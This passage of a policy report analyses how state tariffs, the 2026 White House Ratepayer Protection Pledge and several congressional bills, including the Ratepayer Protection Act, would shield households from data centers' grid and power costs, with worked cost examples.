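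The biggest drop, about 17 gigawatts, came when a developer only had to ask for a study and pay at most about $100,000. That is very little compared with the cost of a data center, so most of the dropped requests were probably speculative, or duplicates of requests made to other utilities. The next drop, about 7.4 gigawatts, is harder to interpret because developers by then had to make large financial commitments, and some may have taken real projects to another state.

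AEP Ohio credits the tariff for the drop. But the Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues that the utility never gave regulators concrete evidence for the 30 gigawatts (The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). If the association is right, most of the demand the tariff removed did not exist. Removing it would still be useful, since inflated forecasts can raise everyone's bills. The utility says it will use the smaller figure in PJM's transmission planning.

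The tariff came too late to cover much of the growth in demand. AEP Ohio signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before it took effect, more than two thirds of the 17,861 megawatts the utility had under contract in February.

In August 2026, Ohio's regulator ordered AEP Ohio to add further customer protections (Ford, 2026, *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*). Five data center companies also provided $8.4 million for help with bills. That is enough for about 21,000 people (Shillcock, 2026, *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*), or about $400 each.

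### Oregon's new division of costs

A long contract commits a data center to keep paying its rate, but the rate may still be too low to cover the cost of serving it. Oregon addressed both the commitment and the rate. Its POWER Act of 2025 requires a separate customer class for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, with rates that reflect the cost of serving that class. Oregon's commission first applied the law in its order of May 7, 2026.

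The order's main tool is a formula that PGE calls the peak growth modifier. Ordinarily, a utility might divide the cost of a new power plant among customer classes according to their shares of total peak demand. The modifier instead uses their shares of the growth in peak demand. If new plants and lines cost $100 million a year, and data centers account for 10% of the system's peak but caused 80% of its recent growth, they would pay $10 million a year under the ordinary method and $80 million under the modifier.

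PGE wanted to return the cost of each investment to the general pool after a period that would start at three years and lengthen to ten. The commission refused, finding that assigning the costs with no time limit would be fairer and would fit the law's aim of keeping other customers from subsidizing data centers. The costs stay with the customer classes that caused the growth until someone shows that the equipment's use has changed.

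The order also covers the cost of the power itself. PGE testified that growth had raised its power costs by more than the $40.8 million it added in revenue, and that its existing method did not assign the difference, roughly $12.4 million, according to growth. The commission approved a similar growth-based adjustment for 2027 and left later years for another case.

New rates took effect on July 8, 2026. Data centers' rates rose by an average of 29%, while residential rates fell by 1.3%, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers* (2026). A typical household saves $1.91 a month, or about $23 a year. Though the saving is small, this is the clearest case of a state rule lowering household bills.

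Data centers still pay far less per kilowatt-hour than households. Before the law, they paid about 8 cents and households close to 20 (Samayoa, 2026, *Portland General Electric’s data center customers to pay more for electricity*). A 29% increase would raise the data center rate to just over 10 cents. The gap does not prove that households are subsidizing data centers, because households also need poles, wires and transformers on their own streets and use power less steadily.

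The order covers only PGE. The commission is applying the law to PacifiCorp, another large utility, in a separate case, and may take up Idaho Power later, according to Moser and Stevens.

### Virginia and Texas

Virginia regulators settled the contract terms but postponed deciding how to divide the costs. Dominion Energy had asked to collect $822 million more in 2026 and a further $345 million in 2027, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025). WYDaily's *SCC Creates New Class for Large-Scale Energy Users* (2025) reported that the commission approved a smaller increase and created a class called GS-5, effective January 1, 2027, for customers of 25 megawatts or more. Data centers must sign 14-year contracts with fees for leaving early.

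The commission asked Dominion to propose, in its 2027 rate case, a new way to assign power plant costs. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, concluded that customers would get no real relief on their bills soon. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025) was more positive about the order's stronger financial requirements. Both assessments are reasonable because the contracts reduce the risk of stranded equipment later but do little to lower current rates.

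Texas focused on who may connect to the grid. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, directs the state's utility commission to write connection standards for sites above 75 megawatts, partly to keep ratepayers from paying for equipment that ends up unused, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

The commission's March 2026 draft included a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt data center. The final rule, adopted on September 18, dropped the fee (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Developers now pay a flat $100,000 to start a study. A project can fall 24 months behind schedule before its utility must report the unused capacity to the grid operator, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up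 the Grid* (2026). The utility then deducts any unpaid bills from the developer's financial security and returns the rest.

Texas has more speculative demand than Ohio did. Its grid operator has requests for 474 gigawatts, and in August Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audits them. Ohio's experience suggests that even a $100,000 charge will remove many requests, but that a fair number of those who pay it will not sign a contract.

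### Costs beyond the reach of state regulators

Even a strict tariff leaves households exposed to prices in PJM's capacity auction. State regulators can influence who pays, because the effect on customers depends partly on how utilities divide capacity costs, as Beer and colleagues note. But assigning data centers a larger share does not lower the price of the capacity that households need, and New Jersey cannot impose a tariff on data centers in Virginia.

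Transmission causes a similar problem, because FERC sets its wholesale rates. AMP and Buckeye Power, which supply Ohio's city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, argued in their *Joint Post-Hearing Brief* (2025) that neither the settlement Ohio adopted nor the data center companies' alternative did enough about transmission cost shifting.

A state can charge a data center for a line that serves nobody else, as Oregon's order does. Lines that are part of a larger network are harder to assign to one customer. An association of industrial customers pointed out in the Oregon case that FERC has long opposed charging one customer directly for such lines. The commission instead put shared lines into its growth formula, which divides PGE's costs among its customers but does not affect what other utilities charge.

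Oregon's commission also found that very large customers use up scarce clean power and transmission capacity across the region, but that the effect on other customers' costs is hard to isolate. To compensate, it added a charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centers of 100 megawatts or more. A 100-megawatt site running at 80% of its peak would pay about $7 million a year. The money goes to energy-saving measures, home repairs and small local energy projects that help households struggling with their bills.

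Experts told Utility Dive that it is too soon to know whether large-load tariffs are working, and that states will probably also need broader changes to utility planning and power markets.

### The industry's objections

Data center companies object most strongly to rules that single them out. In Ohio, they supported a competing settlement that would have applied to any large customer, whatever its business. After losing, the Data Center Coalition asked the regulator to reconsider. It called the adopted terms a "knee-jerk, reactive response" and argued that they unlawfully discriminated by line of business, according to News From The States. Manufacturers and other heavy users of electricity took their own challenge to the Ohio Supreme Court because they worried that a utility could single out their industries next.

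Ohio's regulator had already explained the separate treatment in the July 2025 order. It found that data centers bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers do not, according to a passage quoted by EPRI, an electricity research institute. This makes sense if a downturn in AI could cause many data centers to cut back at once. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel wrote in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs onto households.

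Because a factory that closes can also strand equipment, Oregon's commission applied its 90% minimum both to data centers and to other very large customers with similarly steady use. It declined to extend the increase to a third group of industrial customers because it had too little evidence about them. A rule based on how customers use the grid is easier to defend than one based on what they produce, although the POWER Act required Oregon to give data centers their own class.

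The companies also said that some terms were too strict. PGE and the Data Center Coalition wanted the minimum payment to be based on 80% of the capacity a customer reserves, rather than 90%. PGE said that among comparable utilities only Kentucky Power used 90%, and only for customers above 150 megawatts. It warned that data centers might avoid Oregon. Environmental and community groups answered that a lower minimum encourages customers to reserve more than they need. At 80%, a data center can reserve 12.5% more capacity than at 90% for the same minimum payment.

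The commission chose 90% partly because data centers run steadily. PGE's data centers use about 79% of their peak demand on average, so other customers can use the spare capacity only about a fifth of the time, and often not when they need it. The commission also said the law required it to protect other customers, regardless of what other utilities charged.

### Consumer advocates' objections

Consumer advocates think the rules leave too much of the cost with households. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board wanted data centers to pay the full incremental cost of transmission, which is close to the principle in the federal bill. The commission decided that its growth formula and direct charges for lines that serve one customer would be enough.

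The board also said PGE often builds equipment for a data center about two years before the site starts using power, and it asked the commission to keep that equipment out of rates until then. The commission agreed that charging customers well in advance could violate the state's "used and useful" law, but left the question for a future rate case.

The question of who should pay for two substations near Hillsboro, where many of PGE's data centers are, first came up in 2023. The board testified that the substations serve no residential customers and asked the commission to charge large customers for them. PGE replied that they serve several kinds of customers, without saying which. In 2026, the commission still lacked the detail to decide the issue and ordered PGE to study who uses the substations.

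A published tariff partly addresses the complaint about confidential contracts, because every customer above the threshold faces the same basic terms. PGE wanted to keep its detailed credit requirements out of the tariff, but the commission made it publish them and apply them uniformly.

Oregon kept individual contracts, however. Verrus, a company that favors flexible data centers, proposed a separate published rate for sites that can cut their use at busy times by at least 20 megawatts or a quarter of their peak, whichever is greater. The commission preferred to reward such sites through special contracts, since the value of flexibility depends on where a data center is and what it can turn off. The commission must approve each contract, but other customers will find the terms harder to compare than those of a published rate.

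## The voluntary pledge of March 2026 and the first bills in Congress

A state tariff protects ratepayers only where a regulator has adopted one, and by early 2026 politicians in Washington wanted a national measure. President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union speech on February 24. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, according to the EPA (2026). Trump acknowledged at the signing that the pledge was partly for public relations, saying data centers "need some P.R. help," Inside Climate News reported. Members of Congress, meanwhile, were writing bills that went much further, including one to take data centers off the grid and another to stop their construction.

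### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments. The companies will meet their new demand by "build[ing], bring[ing], or buy[ing]" power from plants that are "new or otherwise additive", and will pay the full cost of that power. They will pay for all the new delivery equipment their data centers require, including upgrades to the wider network. They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not". They promise to hire and train local workers and, whenever possible, to make their backup generators available when the grid is short of power.

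The commitment on power supply adds the most to what states were already doing. Large-load tariffs do not hold down the price in PJM's capacity auction, but new supply could. If a 500-megawatt data center comes with a new plant that reliably produces a little over 500 megawatts at peak demand, the region has about as much capacity for everyone else as before, and the data center should do little to raise the auction price.

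Trump also issued the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), which made a larger claim, that the companies "guarantee that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs". A company could keep all five commitments and household costs could still rise. If its data center opens in 2028 and its new power plant in 2031, other customers could pay higher capacity prices for the three years in between.

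The proclamation declared the pledge to be national policy, but it created no new legal duty to charge data centers more. *Ratepayer Protection Reality*, from the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators, notes that the pledge does not directly change state or federal policy. It still considers the pledge a useful guide for the companies, advocates and officials who have to negotiate the details.

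### What the pledge leaves out

The pledge has no penalties, deadlines or reporting requirements, and it does not define its main terms. CEPR, a progressive research group, called it "a pinky swear with no enforcement mechanisms".

The pledge's missing definitions matter as much as its missing penalties. The pledge does not say whether the new power must be available at the same hours as the data center's demand, or even in the same part of the country. If a data center uses 3.5 terawatt-hours a year and its owner buys that much each year from a new solar farm, the owner could say it has bought new power equal to its demand. But on a winter evening, the data center would still draw up to 500 megawatts from other plants, and the region would still need capacity to serve it. The pledge also leaves open whether an old plant counts as "otherwise additive" if it would have closed without the data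 center's money.

The promise to pay for unused power is just as vague, because the pledge sets no minimum percentage or contract length. Portland General Electric had argued for an 80% minimum before Oregon's regulator chose 90%. The utility later signed the pledge, which either figure could satisfy.

Some people in the electricity business saw little new in the pledge. One observer quoted in Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug* said it describes what a good large-load tariff already looks like. That seems right about the separate rates and minimum payments, but less so about the power supply, since most of these tariffs do not require customers to bring their own.

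State law may also keep companies from arranging their own power supply. *State utility laws are the primary barrier*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that states should let business customers choose their supplier. Where the local utility has a monopoly, a company that wants a new power plant generally has to ask the utility to build it or buy its output. The utility can then charge the company for the cost through a special rate, but the regulator has to approve that rate, so the company cannot keep this part of the pledge by itself.

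### From seven signatories to more than 300

On July 23, Trump expanded the pledge to governors, utilities and the developers that build data centers. By then 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, including 55 utilities and 27 developers, as Boak and Daly reported in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026). The White House has since said that more than 300 organizations have signed, many of them small rural cooperatives, and that they cover about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure reflects the size of the signatories and does not mean that 80% of customers have a protection they could enforce.

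The White House presents the expansion as an answer to skeptics, including *The Wall Street Journal*, who had pointed out that the first signatories do not set power prices. It says the pledge now has commitments from everyone who sets them. But state commissions approve retail rates, and governors usually cannot tell them how to rule. In an addendum to the White House document, the governors promised to carry out the pledge only "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions".

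All 23 governors who signed the July addendum are Republicans. Only four lead states at least partly in PJM: Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia. The governors of Virginia, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland did not sign, although the evidence that data centers raise other people's bills is strongest in the PJM region.

A governor's signature also does not bind the legislature. Brian Kemp of Georgia signed, but his state's legislature did not pass a bill it considered that year to stop utilities from charging regular customers for the cost of serving large data centers. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) give this example in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They think the pledge and the new state tariffs together could work, but they found that only a few states had turned the pledge into law or regulation,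 and only in part. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, four of the first seven signatories, are among its donors.

Even Virginia, which Klaus and MacCarthy consider one of the leaders, only partly protects other customers. Its new class of large customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, but only 60% of the generation. If a data center used none of the power it reserved, other customers might have to cover up to 40% of the generation charges until someone else needed the power.

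The White House publishes the names of the signatories but no figures on how much power they have added or what they have paid for upgrades. Outsiders would find compliance hard to check because the pledge sets no baseline for measuring new demand and many contracts between utilities and data centers are confidential. At the July event Trump said that household bills "will actually come down" because data centers would have power left over for the grid, but the companies promised extra supply for the public only "where possible". Boak and Daly wrote that it was unclear whether consumers would see real savings.

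### How the bills compare

At least three of the bills, Cotton's, Hawley's and Van Hollen's, were already in the Senate when the companies signed the pledge, and some later bills were meant to give the pledge legal force. The bills differ most in how they would keep costs away from other ratepayers.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Size of data center | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATA Act | Tom Cotton (R-Ark.) | Any | Frees isolated power systems from federal electricity rules |
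| GRID Act | Josh Hawley (R-Mo.), Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | 20 MW or more | Bars data centers from using the grid |
| No Harm Data Centers Act | Greg Landsman (D-Ohio) | Above 50 MW | Has FERC set the retail rates data centers pay |
| Power for the People Act | Paul Tonko (D-N.Y.) in the House, Chris Van Hollen (D-Md.) in the Senate | Above 50 MW | Gives faster connection to data centers that bring clean power |
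| Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act | Adam Schiff (D-Calif.) | Above 50 MW | Requires new power and flexible use as conditions of connecting |
| FAIR Data Act | Josh Riley (D-N.Y.), Jeff Van Drew (R-N.J.) | 75 MW or more | Has state regulators review a rule against cost shifting |

### The GRID Act and power separate from the grid

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, in the U.S. Senate on February 11. (Sen. Martin Heinrich's GRID Savings Act is a separate bill about connection rules.) Starting 180 days after enactment, the GRID Act would bar companies from building or running a data center of 20 megawatts or more unless all of its power, including backup power, came from sources separate from the grid. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers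 from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026), published by the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, Blumenthal said the aim was for consumers not to "pay a penny more" because of data centers.

Existing data centers would have ten years to leave the grid. To stay connected until then, each would need an annual certificate from the Secretary of Energy stating that the data center does not raise other customers' rates. The Secretary would study who pays for the data center's equipment, how much it adds to peak demand, and how it affects capacity charges and wholesale prices. A data center that did raise rates could still qualify by paying credits to offset the increase.

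This test covers the market effects that a utility's large-load tariff misses, but it would be very hard to apply to one data center at a time. PJM's summer 2026 auction hit its price cap and still fell short of its target. If PJM had removed any single 500-megawatt data center from the forecast, the region would still have been short and the price would probably have stayed at the cap. Each data center might therefore seem to have no effect on the price, even though the market monitor estimated that data centers together added billions of dollars to the charges. The Secretary would have to find a way to divide the joint effect among them, and the bill does not provide one.

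Ari Peskoe, the Harvard lawyer who studied special contracts, told Axios that the rule for new sites "bans all new grid-connected industrial computing facilities." In Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences*, he also said that the rule would be easy to carry out and would generally make data centers pay their full energy costs. A utility cannot shift the cost of serving a data center onto other customers if the rule bars it from connecting the data center.

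Peskoe's reading fits the text of the GRID Act. The bill would prevent the increases in household bills that can occur when a data center needs expensive upgrades, but it would also give up the savings that can occur when the upgrades are cheap. It makes no exception for places with spare capacity or for companies willing to pay for everything built to serve them.

The ten-year exit could also leave households with the cost of abandoned equipment. If a utility has spent $2.5 billion on equipment that lasts 40 years, about $1.9 billion is still unrecovered after ten years. Exit fees would cover some of this where a state tariff requires them, but many older data centers connected before those tariffs existed. The GRID Act does not specify who would pay the rest. If a utility's data centers cover their costs today, forcing them all to leave might raise household bills more than letting them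 stay.

Off-grid data centers would still affect everyone else's energy costs. A data center with its own gas plant competes with utilities for turbines and fuel. Because the bill also requires off-grid backup, the data center would need its own spare generators or batteries, whereas customers on a shared grid can share reserve plants.

Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a Washington lobbying and public affairs firm, told Axios that the bill could stall many projects already under development, because lenders would pull back if they were unsure a site could get power. The bill's text supports that concern, because it treats any data center that is not yet operating as new. A nearly finished campus could therefore lose the right to use a grid connection it already has.

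Craig Lawrence, an energy investor, doubted that the bill was constitutional, since states regulate utilities, and expected courts to overturn it. Hawley and Blumenthal tried to prepare for a court challenge by including a finding that data centers and their power supply substantially affect interstate commerce. Lawrence's objection looks weaker than the practical ones, because the division between federal and state authority over electricity comes largely from the Federal Power Act, which Congress can amend.

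Analysts at Capstone, a policy research firm, predicted that large technology companies and others that own existing facilities would "staunchly oppose" the bill, and that independent companies that build new power plants would benefit. Axios considered the bill unlikely to pass in an election year.

### The DATA Act and voluntary off-grid power

Cotton's *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on January 7, would allow off-grid power without requiring it. It would create a category called consumer-regulated electric utilities, which are new systems that generate power and sell it only to new customers, with no physical connection to the grid. These utilities would be exempt from FERC and Energy Department rules on rates, reliability, mergers and connections. A utility that connected to the grid, even for backup, would immediately lose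 the exemption.

Sen. Tom Cotton's office argued that the exemption would let data centers and factories build power systems suited to their needs "without impacting existing power grids". Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, introduced a House version on April 21. He said in Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands* (2026) that the bill would help his state use energy resources that are now stranded, meaning too far from customers to be worth developing.

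The DATA Act protects households from an off-grid company's costs about as well as the GRID Act does, because the company could not pass those costs to a utility's ratepayers. It does not affect existing data centers. It is unclear how many companies would use it. The Congressional Research Service found that most data center developers prefer to buy power from the local utility. A company that gave up even a backup connection would have to ensure the reliability of its power entirely on its own.

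The exemption might also remove less regulation than it seems to. FERC mainly regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and an isolated system selling to customers on its own site would do little of either. The bill does not exempt these systems from environmental, zoning or permitting rules, according to *Senate Proposes Bill to Exempt Isolated Large Loads from Federal Regulation* (2026) in the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter. It also does not clearly override the state laws that give a local utility the sole right to sell power in its territory. R Street considers these laws the main obstacle.

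### Connection rules under FERC

Two Democratic bills would keep data centers on the grid but change the terms on which they connect. Both would have FERC create a queue for data centers, similar to the one it already oversees for new power plants waiting to connect.

Tonko introduced the House version of the *Power for the People Act of 2026* (2026) on April 9. Kathy Castor, who later led the Ratepayer Protection Act with Gabe Evans, was a cosponsor. Van Hollen already had a Senate bill of the same name, according to Axios' *Hawley circulating data center costs bill*. The House bill would give FERC 180 days to order grid operators to set up data center queues. An operator could delay or refuse a connection that was likely to make power less reliable or less affordable for other customers.

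Data centers would move ahead in the queue if they paid for new low-carbon power, used something cleaner than diesel for backup, and met wage and labor standards. The bill defines new power much more tightly than the pledge does. The supply has to be deliverable to the data center, last as long as the data center does, and match its use during peak demand. The solar purchase in the earlier example would fail the peak-demand requirement on a winter evening unless the owner added batteries or agreed to cut the data center's use.

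Under Tonko's bill, a data center would pay for any local transmission upgrade that nobody would need without it. It would also pay the usual rates for its share of the existing transmission grid, even if its own upgrades cost little. For the power plants and local lines that states control, the bill only asks states to consider a separate class of rates for data centers. The Ratepayer Protection Act later used the same approach.

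Schiff's *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on May 18, would turn some of these incentives into requirements. A customer with a load above 50 megawatts could connect to the interstate transmission system only if it arranged enough new generation to match its needs and signed a binding agreement to cut its use when asked. The new generation would not have to be low-carbon. The customer would also pay the full cost of the network upgrades assigned to it, with no refunds or later credits.

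Two other provisions address problems that have already appeared in PJM. An existing power plant could not stop supplying the grid to serve a data center if that left other customers short, unless new generation replaced it. Grid operators would also need at least one forecast that counts large projects only if they have proof of commitment, such as a signed contract or collateral. This could help with the inflated forecasts that consumer advocates complain about, though the bill does not require operators to use that forecast in a capacity auction.

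Schiff's staff said the bill was meant to enforce the pledge, according to coverage collected in *Sen. Schiff Introduces Legislation to Ensure Fair and Affordable Energy Costs* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Peskoe thought the idea was generally feasible because data center companies have experience buying their own power, but he noted that many state laws require new customers to buy all their electricity from the local utility. Schiff's bill keeps state authority over retail service, so it might require a company to arrange new power in a state where the company cannot buy it directly. The utility would then have to arrange the supply for the company.

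The industry did not reject federal legislation outright. One representative said its members were working with Congress to write into law their commitment to pay the full cost of service. Many different bills would fit that position, since "cost of service" may or may not include new power plants or the effect on capacity prices.

### Federal or state control of retail rates

Landsman's *No Harm Data Centers Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. House on March 20, would shift the most authority from the states to the federal government. FERC would gain sole authority over the retail rates that most utilities charge data centers above 50 megawatts. Those rates would have to include the full cost of the lines and power plants needed to connect data centers and keep the grid reliable as their demand grows. Utilities could not shift any of that cost to other customers, and violations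 could cost up to $10 million a day.

Landsman had started with a much milder proposal in December 2025, when he and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, called for FERC to hold a conference and write a report (Office of Rep. Greg Landsman, *Landsman, Beyer Introduce Bill to Protect Residents from Rising Costs*, 2025).

His later bill exempts cooperatives, utilities owned by states and cities, and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, and it does not apply on Texas's separate grid. A developer could avoid FERC's rates by building on the Texas grid or in an area served by an exempt utility.

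Maureen Willis, who represents residential customers as the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, strongly supported the ban on cost shifting but opposed displacing Ohio's regulator. She suggested in Mahoning Matters' *Ohio Democratic congressman introduces bill requiring data centers to pay* that Congress set the rule and let state commissions implement and enforce it. Landsman replied that he wanted "real change" and did not expect Ohio to act, though the state had approved AEP Ohio's data center tariff the year before.

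Willis has the stronger argument, partly because two regulators would have to divide one utility's costs. Suppose new equipment costs $100 million a year. FERC decides that data centers caused $60 million of that, but the state regulator thinks they caused $80 million and sets other customers' rates to recover only $20 million. The utility is then $20 million short, and somebody has to decide whether households or shareholders will cover it. A state regulator that sets all the rates can at least make sure they cover the full cost.

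The FAIR Data Act is closer to what Willis wanted. According to Rep. Josh Riley's office, it would stop investor-owned utilities from charging households and small businesses for upgrades that serve data centers of 75 megawatts or more. It would work through PURPA, the 1978 law that lists standards for state regulators to consider, and leave ratemaking with the states. Regulators may decline a PURPA standard, so to encourage them to adopt this one, the bill would require a state to certify that it prevents cost shifting to receive certain help from the Energy Department.

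Unlike the White House pledge, Riley and Van Drew's bill would also require any data center that claims it will lower local electricity bills to report every year on whether the savings appeared. FERC would report annually to Congress on how data centers affect rates and reliability across the country.

### The case for a moratorium

Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. The bill would ban building new data centers or expanding existing ones until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

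Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want safeguards to ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in its economic gains, and that data centers do not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. In his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders said that AI is changing the world faster than Congress can understand it, and that a few billionaires should not decide the outcome. On this view, a pause would give democratic government time to respond, and making data centers pay their own power bills would not be enough, because a company could do that and still build AI that puts people out of work or endangers them.

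Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, to address the objection that other countries would move ahead. Sanders' office pointed out that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had said they would support slowing down if others did too.

A moratorium could do more to lower PJM's capacity prices than any tariff, because nearly all of the cost the market monitor attributes to data centers comes from ones that are not yet running. It could not change prices through May 2029, which past auctions have already set. In places with spare capacity, it would also prevent the savings that new customers can bring.

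Klaus and MacCarthy thought the federal bill was "almost certainly going nowhere" in the current Congress. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Local opposition has been more effective. By the count Klaus and MacCarthy cite, it blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025.

In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers. Only 15% of opponents gave higher utility bills or energy costs as a reason, while half mentioned the effect on resources. Even a pledge that fully protected ratepayers would therefore leave most of the opposition in place.

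## What the Ratepayer Protection Act says and how it would work

The Ratepayer Protection Act would have added a 22nd standard, for data centers, to the standards for electric utilities in the U.S. Congress' *Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978* (1978), or PURPA. The existing standards cover subjects from seasonal rates to electric vehicle charging. State regulators must consider each standard, but they may refuse to adopt it.

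The new paragraph is worded as a command that utilities "shall" charge large customers in a certain way. States can refuse under older parts of PURPA that the bill left in place, so someone who read only the new paragraph could easily mistake it for a binding rule.

### The standard's three clauses

Under the first clause, a large-load customer's rate must cover the "full, incremental cost" of every upgrade "necessary to serve" that customer, whether a power plant, a transmission line or local equipment. This applies even if the customer ends its contract or stops buying power. PURPA's definition of a rate includes contracts, so a utility could not avoid the standard by negotiating a price privately, though the price could stay confidential.

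The bill sets no minimum payment, contract length or exit fee, so a state could choose any terms that bring in enough money. On a strict reading, those terms would have to be tougher than some well-known state tariffs. Suppose the 500-megawatt data center that needs $2.5 billion of upgrades, at $250 million a year, leaves after five years with about $2.2 billion still unrecovered. AEP Ohio's exit fee is three years of payments, which at that tariff's 85% minimum would be about $640 million, leaving other customers exposed to more than $1.5 billion. Oregon's order allows a departing customer to owe less if another customer takes over the equipment, but the bill does not address this.

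The second clause requires the utility to obtain "financial assurances or contributions" that cover the cost of an upgrade before making the upgrade. In the example, that means $2.5 billion in guarantees, collateral or cash. AEP Ohio asks for security equal to half of the minimum charges and exempts customers with very strong credit. The bill has no such exemption, but it doesn't define an acceptable assurance, so a regulator might accept a written guarantee from a rich parent company, which would cost the company little. If the regulator instead required a bank's letter of credit, with a hypothetical fee of 1% a year, the data center would pay $25 million annually for the letter.

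A utility usually earns no return on equipment that a customer has paid for, so it would rather build with its own money and take a guarantee from the customer than take the customer's cash.

The third clause defines a large-load customer as one that, on or after the date of enactment, requests or signs an agreement to buy electricity for facilities with a combined peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site or campus. Existing data centers would keep their current terms until they signed a new agreement, such as a renewal or an expansion. A developer that had applied before enactment but signed afterward would also count. The cutoff date could still exclude a great deal of demand. AEP Ohio, for example, signed contracts for more than 12,000 megawatts before its own tariff took effect.

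Developers might also avoid the standard by staying under 100 megawatts, because the bill does not define "site" or "campus". A company could build two 90-megawatt data centers a few miles apart. Or three tenants on one campus could each buy 60 megawatts directly from the utility, and each might count as a separate customer below the threshold. If their landlord bought all 180 megawatts, the standard would apply.

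### How the definition changed from April to July

The Senate bill differs from the first public draft mainly in how it defines a large-load customer. The clauses on cost recovery and financial assurance hardly changed, and neither did the deadlines for state regulators.

| Version | Customers of 100 MW or more that it covers |
|---|---|
| House discussion draft, April 22 | Any non-residential retail customer, if its facilities share a single connection to the grid |
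| H.R. 9340, June 18 | Any non-residential customer |
| House substitute, July | Only facilities that use electricity primarily for information technology |
| S. 5028, July 16 | Only facilities that use electricity primarily for information technology |

The April draft from the U.S. House of Representatives had a loophole that would have exempted a 180-megawatt campus with two separate 90-megawatt connections, because its buildings did not share a single connection. Evans and Castor's June House bill dropped the requirement that buildings share a connection. It also replaced "retail electric customer" with "electric consumer", which changed little because PURPA already defines an electric consumer as a buyer that does not resell the power.

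The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) then made a much larger change, limiting the standard to facilities that use power primarily for data storage and computing. A 300-megawatt steel mill would have counted under the June bill but not under the substitute. According to Davidson's *House committee approves data center energy bill* (2026), House leaders made the change before the committee's July meeting on the bill. Husted's Senate bill contains the same limit, worded slightly differently.

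*Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the data center industry opposed the late changes. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects to limiting the act to data centers. It has a good point, since the cost-recovery rule doesn't depend on what the customer makes. Even if data centers pose a special risk, as Ohio's regulator found, the June definition would have covered them too.

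The new limit also creates borderline cases. Suppose a manufacturer's campus uses 60 megawatts for computing and 50 for assembly lines. The standard applies if a regulator measures the whole campus, which uses 110 megawatts, mostly for computing, but not if the regulator measures only the computer building, which uses less than 100. Bitcoin mines probably count, because they use nearly all their power for computation.

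### What "full, incremental cost" could mean

The bill does not define "full, incremental cost". PURPA's first standard, from 1978, already calls for each customer class's rates to reflect the cost of serving that class, "to the maximum extent practicable". The new standard is stricter because it applies to a single customer and has no such qualification. Congress also wrote rules on how regulators should measure cost under the 1978 standard. The bill has no such rules for the new standard, so each regulator would have to work out its own method.

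One choice is whether the customer pays at the start or over time. Paying up front for the data center's equipment would cost $2.5 billion. If the utility finances the equipment over 40 years on the same terms as the earlier $100 million substation, depreciation and the utility's return add up to about $6.3 billion, before taxes and upkeep. Either amount could be the "full" cost, since the larger one includes compensation to the utility for being repaid over time.

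It is harder to tell whether what the data center pays through the ordinary rate counts toward the cost of the upgrades. In the worked example, with $2.5 billion of upgrades, the pooled rate of about $53 per megawatt-hour brings in $186 million a year from the data center. The upgrades cost $250 million a year, so the standard would require the utility to collect at least another $64 million from the data center. Otherwise, that $64 million would add $32 a year to the household's bill.

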